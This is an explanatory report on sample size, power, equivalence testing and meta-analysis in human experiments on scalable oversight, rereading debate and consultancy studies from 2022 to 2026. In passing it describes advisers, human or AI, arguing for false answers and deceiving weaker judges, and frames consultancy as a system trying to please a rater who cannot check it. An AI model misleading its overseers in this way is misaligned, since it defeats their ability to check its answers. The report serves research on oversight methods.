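# Statistical power and sample size in human studies of scalable oversight

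## Human studies of AI oversight and the statistics they rely on

Scalable oversight aims to help people supervise AI systems that are more capable or better informed than they are. Developers train current systems partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one will reward both alike. The best-known method of scalable oversight is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two advisers argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks one. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who knows much less than either adviser can still find the true answer.

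Researchers test such methods on people, in experiments that resemble clinical trials. Judges make some of their judgments with the help of the method and others with a different kind of help or none, where a judgment is one judge's decision on one question. Each of these conditions is an arm of the experiment, and the researchers compare the share of correct judgments between arms. The differences are often around ten percentage points, and some of the best-known studies used about twenty judges. With differences and samples of this size, chance can hide a real benefit. A study is less likely to miss a benefit if it has high statistical power, which is the probability of a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists.

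### Why the judges know less than their advisers

Nobody can yet run the experiment that matters most, in which people supervise an AI that surpasses every human expert. Even if such a system existed, no one could mark the judges' answers. Researchers therefore use questions whose answers somebody already knows, and recruit judges who do not know them. The field calls this design sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of a weaker group of people, who use it, and a stronger group, whose performance they try to match. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used a common simplification and replaced the stronger group with an answer key. (Their judges were language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, standing in for people.)

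The accuracy figure is meaningful only if the gap in knowledge is real. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an earlier study in which people who conversed with a language model had outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who went beyond a single turn of conversation were less likely to answer correctly. The reanalysis suggests that part of the gain came from participants answering questions themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. This strategy can produce accurate answers without anyone evaluating what the model says, and its advantage shrinks as models come to know everything that their users know.

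One way experimenters have created the gap is to hide a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The advisers could read the whole story, about 27,700 characters on average, while the judge saw only the question, two candidate answers and any short quotations the advisers revealed. General knowledge barely helps with questions about fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The method gives tight control but is less realistic. Kenton and colleagues objected that a superhuman AI would also differ from its supervisors in reasoning, mathematics and factual knowledge, and that hiding a text reproduces none of these differences.

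Another way is to choose subjects that the judges have never studied. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote questions on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, and recruited non-experts to judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. This comes closer to the real problem, but people arrive with half-formed beliefs about such subjects, so the study asked every judge for an answer both before and after the debate.

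Limited time also produces a gap. QuALITY's hard questions are those that all readers without a time limit answered correctly but most readers with only 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the time limit served only to select the questions, and the judges worked at their own pace. Judges lost a small number of points for each extra round, because an unlimited debate would eventually have shown them the whole story.

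### A trial of debate

Michael and colleagues used human advisers, mostly members of New York University's debate team, to stand in for the skilled AI debaters of the future.

The judge reads the question and the two answers, and states how probable each one seems. The experimenters have assigned one answer to each debater at random. Both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, in at most 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotations. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows they are real whichever debater chose them. It also holds back the first statement until the second has arrived, because the debater with the false answer often takes longer and the judge could infer the correct answer from the delay. The judge then writes comments or questions, revises the probabilities, and either asks for another round or stops. The judge's last probabilities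 are the final decision, and the judge learns the correct answer only after giving them.

Judges earned a score of log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is their final probability for the correct answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. One who continues twice and ends with 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42 (own arithmetic). The rule penalizes confident errors heavily, which encourages judges to report their probabilities honestly. The headline figure, however, is accuracy, which counts only the share of judgments that were right and ignores how confident judges were.

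Other teams have shortened the procedure. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate for three rounds of at most 150 words per debater. The judge read the finished transcript in the basic version and could comment between rounds in an interactive version. Carro and colleagues also used three rounds, with 100 words per turn, and had each participant judge one debate.

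### A trial of consultancy

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser instead of two opposing debaters. This consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the consultant and then decides. The judge knows that the consultant may be arguing for the wrong answer, but has nobody else to ask. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits, to 1,500 characters with 500 of quotation, so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, they deceived the judge 40% of the time.

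Consultancy represents a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, in which a single system tries to please a rater who cannot check it. The consultant is assigned the true and false answers equally often, so judges start from even odds, as they do in debate, which keeps the comparison fair. A judge who always sides with the consultant will be right in 50% of cases.

### A trial of open consultancy

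In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues ran a version of this with 192 people recruited online, using questions that GPT-4 answers correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time, but not always. Each participant gave probabilities for the possible answers before and after conversing freely with the model. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which the researchers hoped would counteract confirmation bias.

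In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) used the term more narrowly, for a procedure in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for and developers also train it to be as convincing as possible. If the true side of a question is easier to argue convincingly, a consultant trained this way will choose the true side, even if it is otherwise untrustworthy. Kenton and colleagues, and later Recchia and colleagues, kept the free choice of answer but left out the training.

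When an adviser is free to choose which answer to argue for and is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%, and a method has to beat that figure to be worth using. The hard part for the judge is spotting the minority of cases where the adviser is wrong. In a study by Kenton and colleagues, model judges were about equally convinced by a consultant who had chosen the right answer and by one who had chosen the wrong one.

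### What the accuracy figure stands against

An accuracy of 84% has no meaning without a second number beside it, and studies differ in which number they choose.

| Point of comparison | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One adviser, right half the time | Michael and colleagues: 84% with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| No adviser | What a judge can guess from the question alone | Khan and colleagues: 88% with debate, 60% without help |
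| The judges' own earlier answers | What they believed before the debate | Carro and colleagues: 57.6% after, 41.3% before |
| The adviser alone | What blind trust would earn | Recchia and colleagues: 75% for the model |
| Full information | A rough ceiling | About 89% for readers with the whole story, the figure that Khan and colleagues adopted |

Consultancy has been the usual baseline, and several researchers consider it too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues, whose own results favoured debate over consultancy, noted that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant has an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argued that a win for debate over consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. *Debate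 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly argues that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy "artificially weak".

The alternatives also have faults. An unaided judge in a hidden-text experiment has seen none of the text, so almost any adviser will look useful by comparison. The adviser's own accuracy is a demanding standard today. But because current models are mostly truthful, a protocol of believing everything the AI claims would do well by that standard while providing no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concluded that judge accuracy is the wrong measure and proposed measuring how much more credence an adviser earns by arguing for the truth than for the falsehood. Human studies have continued to report accuracy, so the statistics below concern accuracy.

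### Chance, error and power

If judges using some method would be right 70% of the time in the long run, a study that collects 100 judgments will rarely find exactly 70 correct. It may find 66 or 75. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a proportion p and n judgments, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is 4.6 percentage points (own arithmetic).

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed figure. For 70 correct judgments out of 100, it runs from about 61% to 79% (own arithmetic). If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true value (Gan, 2025, *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*). More judgments narrow the interval, though slowly. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives the margin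 on either side as about 1/√n for n observations when the proportion is near 50%, the worst case, so a margin of five points takes about 400 observations.

When two arms differ, researchers have to decide whether chance could plausibly have produced the difference. They usually compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true difference. The result counts as statistically significant if the p-value is at or below a significance level fixed in advance, which is 0.05 in most fields.

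This procedure can go wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when a useless method appears to help, and the significance level caps the probability of this error. At a level of 0.05, one useless method in twenty will on average yield a significant difference. A false negative occurs when the method does help but the study fails to show it. The probability of a false negative depends on the size of the true effect and the number of judgments, and statistical power is one minus that probability. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which means accepting a 20% risk of missing a real effect. Gan noted that accepting a 20% risk of a false negative but only a 5% risk of a false positive reflects a greater concern with false positives.

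A comparison that finds no significant difference is a null result, even if a real difference exists. If debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and a study collects 100 judgments in each arm, the study has about a 32% chance of finding a significant difference (own arithmetic). About two out of three such studies would therefore report a null result despite the improvement.

### How many judgments each arm needs

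The number of judgments that would give 80% power follows from the standard error. When each arm contains n judgments, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies in the two arms. An observed difference is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true one, so if the true difference sat exactly at 1.96 standard errors, only about half of all studies would reach significance. For 80% of them to do so, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Hickey and colleagues list both values, 1.960 and 0.842, among the conventional ones. The true difference must therefore equal about 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives approximately 7.85, and solving for n gives:

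judgments per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Medical researchers use the same formula. *Characterization of the gut microbiome in Alzheimer disease and mild cognitive impairment*, a study of older adults in Uganda, applied it to expected proportions of 70% and 20% and calculated a required sample of 12 people per group. Oversight methods seldom produce a 50-point gap, and the required sample size rises steeply as the gap narrows.

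If unaided accuracy is 60% and a method raises it to 70%, the bracket contains 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. Dividing by the squared difference, 0.01, gives 45, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 353 judgments per arm, or about 706 in total. If the method raises accuracy only to 65%, the bracket contains 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675, the squared difference is 0.0025, and the result is about 1,470 per arm, or nearly 3,000 in total. Hickey and colleagues give a version of the formula that pools the two accuracies when setting the threshold for significance. It gives about 356 and 1,471 per arm, so the choice of formula makes little difference here (own arithmetic throughout).

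Halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. Detecting an effect of ten points calls for a standard error of about 3.6 points, and detecting an effect of five points calls for about 1.8. The exact ratio here is 4.16 because right-or-wrong answers vary most when accuracy is near 50%, and 65% is closer to that than 70%. For the same reason, a ten-point gain near the top of the scale takes fewer judgments to detect, about 196 per arm for 80% against 90% (own arithmetic).

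A study can be large enough for one of its comparisons and much too small for another. If the true accuracies matched those Khan and colleagues observed, a new study would need about 35 judgments per arm to distinguish debate (88%) from no adviser (60%), but about 218 per arm to distinguish debate from consultancy (78%) (own arithmetic).

All these figures assume that the judgments are independent, meaning that knowing whether one was correct doesn't help predict whether another in the same arm was. The formula therefore can't be used for a before-and-after comparison like that of Carro and colleagues, where the same people answer twice. The assumption also fits badly with experiments that reuse judges and questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their debates were not strictly independent, because they drew several questions from each story, held more than one debate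 on some questions, and had a different mix of participants in each arm. Their judges also differed in skill, and the best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them. Judgments that share a judge or a question tend to resemble one another, which statisticians call clustering. When each judge works in only one arm, 353 judgments from twenty people therefore carry less information than 353 from 353 people.

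## How to tell an uninformative null result from an informative one

Researchers often read a null result as proof that a method has no effect, when the study may only have been too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result. When Recchia and colleagues found that their aids gave judges no overall advantage, they concluded only that giving judges meaningful assistance "is not trivial".

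A confidence interval helps to separate the two cases, because it contains the true differences that the data do not contradict. A reader can use it in four steps:

1. Find the number of independent observations in each arm.
2. Build the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy.
3. Compare the interval with the smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest improvement that would change what one does with the oversight method.
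4. Conclude "no worthwhile effect" if the whole interval lies below the smallest effect of interest. Conclude "cannot tell" if the interval contains both zero and the smallest effect of interest.

The count in step 1 is often much lower than the number of judgments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after an AI debate or an AI consultancy. Participants averaged 8.8 debate sessions each, so the 448 sessions came from about 51 people. Accuracy after debate was 70.1%. The standard error is about 2.2 points if all 448 judgments were independent, and about 6.4 points if each person's judgments were so alike that they amounted to one observation (own arithmetic). The right value is usually between the two. A reader who has only a paper's totals can calculate the confidence interval under both assumptions and check whether the conclusion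 changes. The interval can widen further when many judges answer the same questions.

An invented study with 50 independent judgments in each arm illustrates steps 2 to 4. Unaided judges are right 60% of the time, and judges who watch a debate are right 65% of the time. (65% of 50 is not a whole number, but round figures keep the arithmetic simple.) The standard error of the difference is 9.7 points, so the 95% interval is 5 ± 19 points, or about −14 to +24 (own arithmetic). If a developer's threshold for adopting debate is a gain of 10 points, the conclusion is "cannot tell", because the interval contains both that gain and zero.

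A study of this size was unlikely to settle the question. If debate raised accuracy from 60% to 70%, the study would have only about an 18% chance of showing a significant difference. Its minimum detectable effect is about 24 points, more than twice the ten-point differences common in oversight experiments (own arithmetic).

The smallest effect of interest has to be chosen independently of the data, or a reader can pick whichever threshold gives the preferred answer. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical reform, recommends that researchers choose and justify it on practical, clinical or economic grounds before they see the data. Riesthuis reviewed psychological studies that tested against such a threshold and found that they often did not justify it and that some researchers set it after collecting the data. Many oversight papers state no threshold, so their readers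 should choose one before they look at the interval.

### Power computed from the observed effect

Researchers with a null result sometimes compute the study's power by treating the observed difference as the true one. For the invented study, a true difference of 5 points gives a power of about 8%. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) showed that the p-value completely determines this "observed power", so it adds no information about the null result beyond the p-value.

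The p-value and observed power both come from the same ratio, the observed difference divided by its standard error, which is 0.52 here. A ratio of 0.52 gives a p-value of about 0.61. Observed power is the probability of a ratio beyond 1.96 if the true ratio were 0.52. A larger p-value always means lower observed power, and a p-value of exactly 0.05 means observed power of about 50%. Every clearly non-significant result in a test of this kind therefore has low observed power, which adds no information to the p-value.

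Using observed power to interpret null results can also rank the evidence backwards. Suppose a second invented study, also with 50 judgments per arm, finds 60% without help and 74% with debate. Its p-value is 0.13 and its observed power is 32% (own arithmetic). Advocates of observed power argue that a null result is stronger evidence against an effect when power was high. Because the second study has higher observed power, its 14-point gain would then be better evidence that debate does nothing than the first study's 5-point gain. Hoenig and Heisey called this the "power approach paradox".

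They objected in the same way to treating the minimum detectable effect, computed after a study, as a ceiling on the true effect. In one of their examples, the estimate is 2 and the standard error is 1.0255, which gives a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01 and a null result. The data do not rule out a true effect of 4, which lies inside the interval, even though an effect that large would have produced a significant result 97% of the time.

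The minimum detectable effect can also make a study look less informative than it is. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents, compared a localized warning with a generic one in 114 matched pairs. It reported a minimum detectable effect of 18 points and declined to interpret its null result as equivalence. The 95% interval, −11.4 to +6.1 points, allows for a sizeable loss from the localized warning but excludes a gain of 7 points or more, which a reader could not have learned from the 18-point figure.

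The criticism of observed power does not apply to every power calculation made after the data are in, and Replication Index's blog post *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) relays a warning against extending it that far. The 18% figure for the invented study describes the design, because it was calculated from a gain of 10 points that did not come from the study's results. It is a good reason not to repeat the study at the same size, but a reader still needs the interval to learn which effects the data exclude.

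### Significant results from small studies

Small studies also mislead when they find an effect. With 50 judgments per arm and true accuracies of 60% without debate and 70% with it, the standard error of the difference is about 9.5 points, so a difference must exceed 18.6 points to be significant. Every significant estimate in favour of debate is therefore more than 1.8 times the true gain of 10 points, and these estimates average about 24 points (own arithmetic).

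In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this average divided by the true effect the exaggeration ratio. It is about 2.4 here, compared with 1.12 at 80% power, and they found that it becomes a problem once power falls below about 50%. A significant result can also have the wrong sign, making a helpful method look harmful. In the invented study, fewer than 1% of significant results would have the wrong sign if the true gain were 10 points. If the true gain were 5 points, about 8% would, and the exaggeration ratio would rise to 4.6 (own arithmetic).

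One of their examples was a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents appeared 8 percentage points more likely to have a daughter as their first child. Other research on sex ratios suggested a true difference well under one point. Even if the true difference were one point, significant estimates from such a survey would be about eight times too large on average, and 19% of them would point the wrong way. A sample of nearly 3,000 was small for an effect of that size.

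Exaggerated estimates affect later studies when researchers use them to choose a sample size. If a pilot study reports a gain from 60% to 80%, the sample-size formula gives about 79 judgments per arm. If the true gain is 10 points, a study that size has about 26% power (own arithmetic). Gelman and Carlin insisted that the assumed true effect come from a literature review or other outside evidence, and recommended trying a range of values because nobody knows the right one. They also warned that published estimates are likely to be too high.

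Some researchers dispute how useful these calculations are. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a 2026 reply to Gelman and Carlin, recommends replacing the exaggeration ratio with the critical effect size or an estimate adjusted for the bias. The critical effect size is the smallest observed difference that would be significant, 18.6 points in the example. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quoted Gelman as saying that he thinks of the calculations as having "rhetorical value". For readers of an oversight paper, the critical effect size is the easier check because it requires a standard error but no guess about the true effect. A significant gain that barely exceeds it in a study with few judgments is probably an overestimate.

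### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Failing to find a significant difference does not establish that there is none. An equivalence test instead assumes that the true difference is at least as large as some margin, then checks whether the data contradict that assumption. The margin should be the smallest effect of interest.

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above the negative margin and one for whether it is below the positive margin. Researchers may claim equivalence only if both tests are significant. At a significance level of 0.05, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction, and a 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end.

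An equivalence test, an ordinary test, and a test of whether the effect exceeds the margin can together produce five patterns. The invented results below illustrate each pattern, with 10 points as the smallest effect of interest (own arithmetic).

| Judgments per arm | Accuracy without and with the method | 95% interval for the gain | 90% interval for the gain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
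| 50 | 60%, 65% | −14.0 to 24.0 | −10.9 to 20.9 | Cannot tell |
| 600 | 60%, 65% | −0.5 to 10.5 | 0.4 to 9.6 | Any gain is smaller than 10 points |
| 2,000 | 60%, 65% | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.5 to 7.5 | The method helps, but by less than 10 points |
| 200 | 60%, 70% | 0.7 to 19.3 | 2.2 to 17.8 | The method helps, perhaps by less than 10 points |
| 400 | 60%, 80% | 13.8 to 26.2 | 14.8 to 25.2 | The method helps by more than 10 points |

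The studies with 50 and 600 judgments per arm had the same observed accuracies, and neither found a significant difference. Only the larger one gives a developer grounds to drop the method. Its 95% interval reaches 10.5, slightly past the margin, but the four-step procedure's 95% interval is a little stricter than a formal equivalence test. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided test, which checks whether an effect lies below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter.

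Proving that a small effect is absent takes slightly more data than detecting one. For two arms with the same true accuracy p, adapting the approximation that Lakens gives for averages yields

judgments per arm = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 2p(1 − p) / margin².

The 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided test at 0.05. The 1.282 replaces the 0.842 in the ordinary formula for 80% power because the interval can extend past the margin at either end, and the 20% risk of failure is split equally between the two ends. With 60% accuracy and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives about 1,645 judgments per arm, compared with about 1,470 to detect a 5-point gain. (The match between 1,645 and the multiplier 1.645 is a coincidence.) A margin of 10 points requires about 411 judgments per arm (own arithmetic).

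These figures assume that the method makes no difference. If debate helps by 2 points, a study with 1,645 judgments per arm and a 5-point margin will show equivalence only about 54% of the time. A developer who wants to know only whether the method adds at least 5 points can run a single one-sided test against the upper margin, which takes about 1,190 judgments per arm. With 50 per arm and accuracies near 60%, the 90% confidence interval extends about 16 points on either side of the observed difference, so no result could establish equivalence within 10 points. That requires more than about 130 per arm (own arithmetic).

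A claim of equivalence is uninformative if its margin is too wide. Lakens suggested that researchers with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin could use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. For the study with 50 judgments per arm, that margin would be at least 24 points. The study's 90% interval, from −11 to +21, falls within it, so the paper could claim that debate and no debate are equivalent (own arithmetic). Lakens wanted authors to state their margins in the abstract whenever they claim equivalence, and acknowledged that very wide margins show how little the data exclude.

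*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest effect that its data can rule out. It calls this an "exclusion bound" because nobody chose it in advance as the smallest effect of interest. When the bound is too wide to be useful, the paper labels the result inconclusive. The same wording suits the invented study, whose data rule out gains of 21 points or more but not smaller ones.

An earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), which also tests language-model judges, used three judges from one vendor and reported no meaningful effect on questions of factuality. It counted an effect as meaningful if it was at least 0.02 on the paper's scale. When the study was expanded to 24 judges, only four estimates fell within that threshold, and the authors withdrew the claim. They also disclosed that they had set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results.

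### Pooling several small studies

Researchers can use meta-analysis to combine studies that are individually uninformative. Seven studies with 50 judgments per arm, for example, have 350 per arm in total, close to the 353 needed for 80% power to detect a rise from 60% to 70%. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviews, describes the standard method, a weighted average of the studies' estimates. Each study's weight is one divided by its squared standard error, so a study with four times as many judgments counts about four times as much. The standard error of the average is one divided by the square root of the summed weights.

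Pooling four repetitions of the invented study, each with a standard error of 9.7 points, would lower the standard error to 4.8. If the pooled gain were again 5 points, the 95% interval would run from about −4.5 to +14.5, which still contains both zero and 10. Showing equivalence within 5 points would take about 33 such studies (own arithmetic). The equivalence test also works on pooled results, and Lakens expected that for narrow margins only a meta-analysis would usually have enough power.

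This arithmetic treats every study as an estimate of the same true gain. Oversight experiments differ in their questions, advisers and judges, so the gains probably differ too. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this by assuming that the true gains vary around an average. If they varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the pooled standard error of the four studies would be 5.4 instead of 4.8 (own arithmetic). Even with random effects, an average of debate's gain over consultancy and its gain over no adviser would not estimate either one, because they are different comparisons.

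Deeks and colleagues advise against pooling differences in percentage points unless there is a clear reason to expect them to be consistent across studies, because ratios tend to vary less. The odds ratio, for example, compares the odds of a correct answer in the two arms. A rise from 60% to 70% correct is an odds ratio of about 1.56. For judges who start at 80%, the same odds ratio means a rise to about 86%, a gain of 6 points instead of 10 (own arithmetic). Studies with different baselines could therefore have the same odds ratio but different gains in points.

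A study can be pooled with others only if it reports the number of correct judgments and the total in each arm, or the estimated effect with its standard error. Reporting only that a difference was "not significant" is not enough. If judges or questions recur, the standard error has to account for clustering.

Leaving out studies or analyses does more damage. Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019), in *99% Impossible*, examined what happens when researchers pool the studies in their own paper. They simulated 20 studies of an effect that did not exist, running two analyses of each and keeping the better result. None of the 20 studies was significant, but the pooled estimate was (p = 0.0049). Selective reporting that raises the false-positive rate of a single study to 8% raises that of ten pooled studies to 83%. The bias is in the same direction in every study, so averaging preserves it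 while reducing the random error.

Leaving out whole studies has a similar effect. If researchers run eight studies of a useless method and pool the best five, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 19%, even when they analyse each study as planned. Vosgerau and colleagues would accept a pooled analysis of one's own studies only if the researchers pre-registered every study, followed the plans in all essential respects, and decided which studies to include before running any of them. A team that can run only small debate experiments could meet these conditions by registering the whole series, including the rule for combining the results, before recruiting any judges.

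## Rereading the null results for debate from 2022 to 2024

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) showed judges one argument for each of two answers and found no gain in accuracy. They then gave each side a reply and again found no gain, as reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) took questions from the same dataset, QuALITY, but found judges about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy.

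The early studies may have been too small to detect a benefit. The later ones may also have tested debate in a setting that suits it better, or compared it with something easier to beat. Confidence intervals can show whether size was the problem. The table gives each interval as it would be if every judgment were independent, and a gain of ten points again serves as the smallest effect of interest. (The differences and intervals are own arithmetic from the published figures.)

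| Experiment | Judges | Judgments per arm | Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 | about 4,416 | Quotes and arguments against quotes alone | −2.7 | −4.5 to −0.8 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 13 | not reported | Quotes and arguments against quotes alone | −1.7 | unknown |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | up to 19 | 154 and 96 | Debate against consultancy | +10.5 | 0.0 to +20.9 |
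| Michael and colleagues, AI advisers | up to 19 | 87 and 76 | Debate against consultancy | −2 | −14.5 to +10.5 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI advisers | 21 | about 477 | Debate against consultancy | +10 | +5.3 to +14.7 |

### Arguments for judges who could search the story

In the single-turn study, 14 freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, most of them science fiction. For each question, they wrote an argument of at most 500 characters for one of two answers and backed it with one to three quotes. The 194 judges, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story in that time. One arm gave judges only the story, another added the writers' quotes, and a third added both the quotes and the arguments. The effect of the arguments is the difference between the second and third arms.

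Three judges answered each question in each arm. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments, two per question, which makes 1,472 questions and 4,416 judgments per arm (own arithmetic). The experiment was probably somewhat larger, because the published dataset excludes arguments about stories from QuALITY's private test set.

The paper lists accuracies for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. One group contains about half of the questions. If the other two split the rest evenly, judges were right 67.2% of the time with the story alone, 73.2% with quotes, and 70.6% with quotes and arguments (own arithmetic). Adding the arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy in all three groups, by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

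Parrish and colleagues reported no significance test for this comparison, so a reader has to build the interval from the counts. The right width depends on how much the judgments resemble one another:

- If all 4,416 judgments per arm were independent, the interval runs from −4.5 to −0.8 points.
- If the three judgments on each question amounted to one observation, it runs from −5.9 to +0.6.
- If all the judgments by each of the 194 workers amounted to one observation, it runs from −11.6 to +6.3 (own arithmetic).

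None of these intervals reaches +10, so the conclusion of "no worthwhile effect" holds even under the harshest assumption. That assumption is almost certainly too harsh, because workers rotated through the three arms and the arms shared their questions. A skilled worker or an easy question therefore raised accuracy in every arm and had little effect on the difference between them. It is less clear whether the arguments did harm, since only the narrowest interval excludes zero.

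The result is informative about a narrow setting, in which people skim a story under time pressure with the best quotes already in front of them. Judges with arguments took a median of 57 seconds, only three more than judges with quotes alone. Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them from the start or given up on them. Parrish and colleagues wrote that their study was not strong evidence against the broader usefulness of debate, and suggested that debate might need several turns.

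Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study tested that suggestion with far fewer judges. They hired 32 freelancers, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who performed best. In the main experiment, a judge answered each question once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. In the comparison arm, judges saw quotes but no arguments. Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. They worked under two payment schemes, and under one of them abstaining paid better unless they were at least 75% sure.

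Excluding abstentions, judges' accuracy under the ordinary payment scheme was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them. Under the scheme that encouraged abstaining, it was 82% to 83% in both arms. Across both schemes and both rounds, accuracy averaged 1.7 percentage points lower with arguments (own calculation). In a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's results across conditions, the researchers found no significant effect of the arguments.

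The paper doesn't state how many judges were in that analysis, but the number can be worked out from the reported effect of the payment scheme on the slider ratings, F(1,12) = 13.2. When every judge works under every combination of conditions, the second number in the brackets is one less than the number of judges. The analysis therefore used 13 judges, and presumably the other three had not completed every condition.

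With 13 judges, the power of the test depends on how much the effect of the arguments varied between judges. Each judge provides one difference, which is their accuracy with arguments minus their accuracy without them. With so few judges, the usual multiplier of 2.80 rises to about 3.05 because researchers have to estimate the spread of these differences from the data. Dividing 3.05 by √13 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 0.85 standard deviations of the differences (own arithmetic). Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

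The study could reliably detect a gain of ten percentage points only if the judge-level differences had a standard deviation below about 12 points. The paper reports neither that standard deviation nor the number of judgments per arm. If each judge answered 25 questions in each arm and was right 80% of the time, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, or 8 points with 50 questions per arm (own arithmetic).

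The confidence interval is again more informative than the minimum detectable effect. Because the observed difference was slightly negative, the interval would reach +10 only if the standard deviation exceeded about 19 points, but it would reach +5 if the standard deviation exceeded about 11 (own arithmetic). The two-turn study therefore probably excludes a ten-point gain but could easily have missed a five-point one. The paper does not report the 13 differences, which would allow a firmer conclusion.

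### Gains over consultancy when the story was hidden

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people who served as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. They collected 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies. The reported accuracies were 84% for debate and 74% for consultancy, or 130 and 71 correct judgments. Comparing these proportions gives p = 0.043, which matches the published p = 0.04. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points, so the data are consistent with either a large or a negligible benefit from debate. If one more debate had ended with the wrong answer, the p-value would have been 0.06 (own arithmetic).

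The observed difference of 10.5 points is just above the roughly 10.1 points needed for significance at these sample sizes, so it is probably an overestimate. If the true accuracies were 84% and 74%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 46% of the time (own arithmetic).

The published test treated all 250 judgments as independent. In an appendix, Michael and colleagues fitted a model that gives each judge a separate skill level, which can differ between debate and consultancy. The difference in accuracy between the two remained significant, at p = 0.0487. For a typical judge, the model implies about 86% accuracy with human debate and 75% with human consultancy (own arithmetic). A few skilled judges therefore do not explain the result, but the evidence remains weak.

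The model does not account for judgments that share a question or story. The human debates averaged 2.87 per story and the human consultancies 1.88, so they covered roughly 54 and 51 stories. If all judgments about a story counted as one observation, the interval would run from −5 to +26 points (own arithmetic). The researchers checked for this clustering by comparing the variation in correctness within stories to the variation across the whole sample, and found little difference. That suggests the interval that assumes independent judgments is closer to the truth, although two or three judgments per story are too few for a sensitive check.

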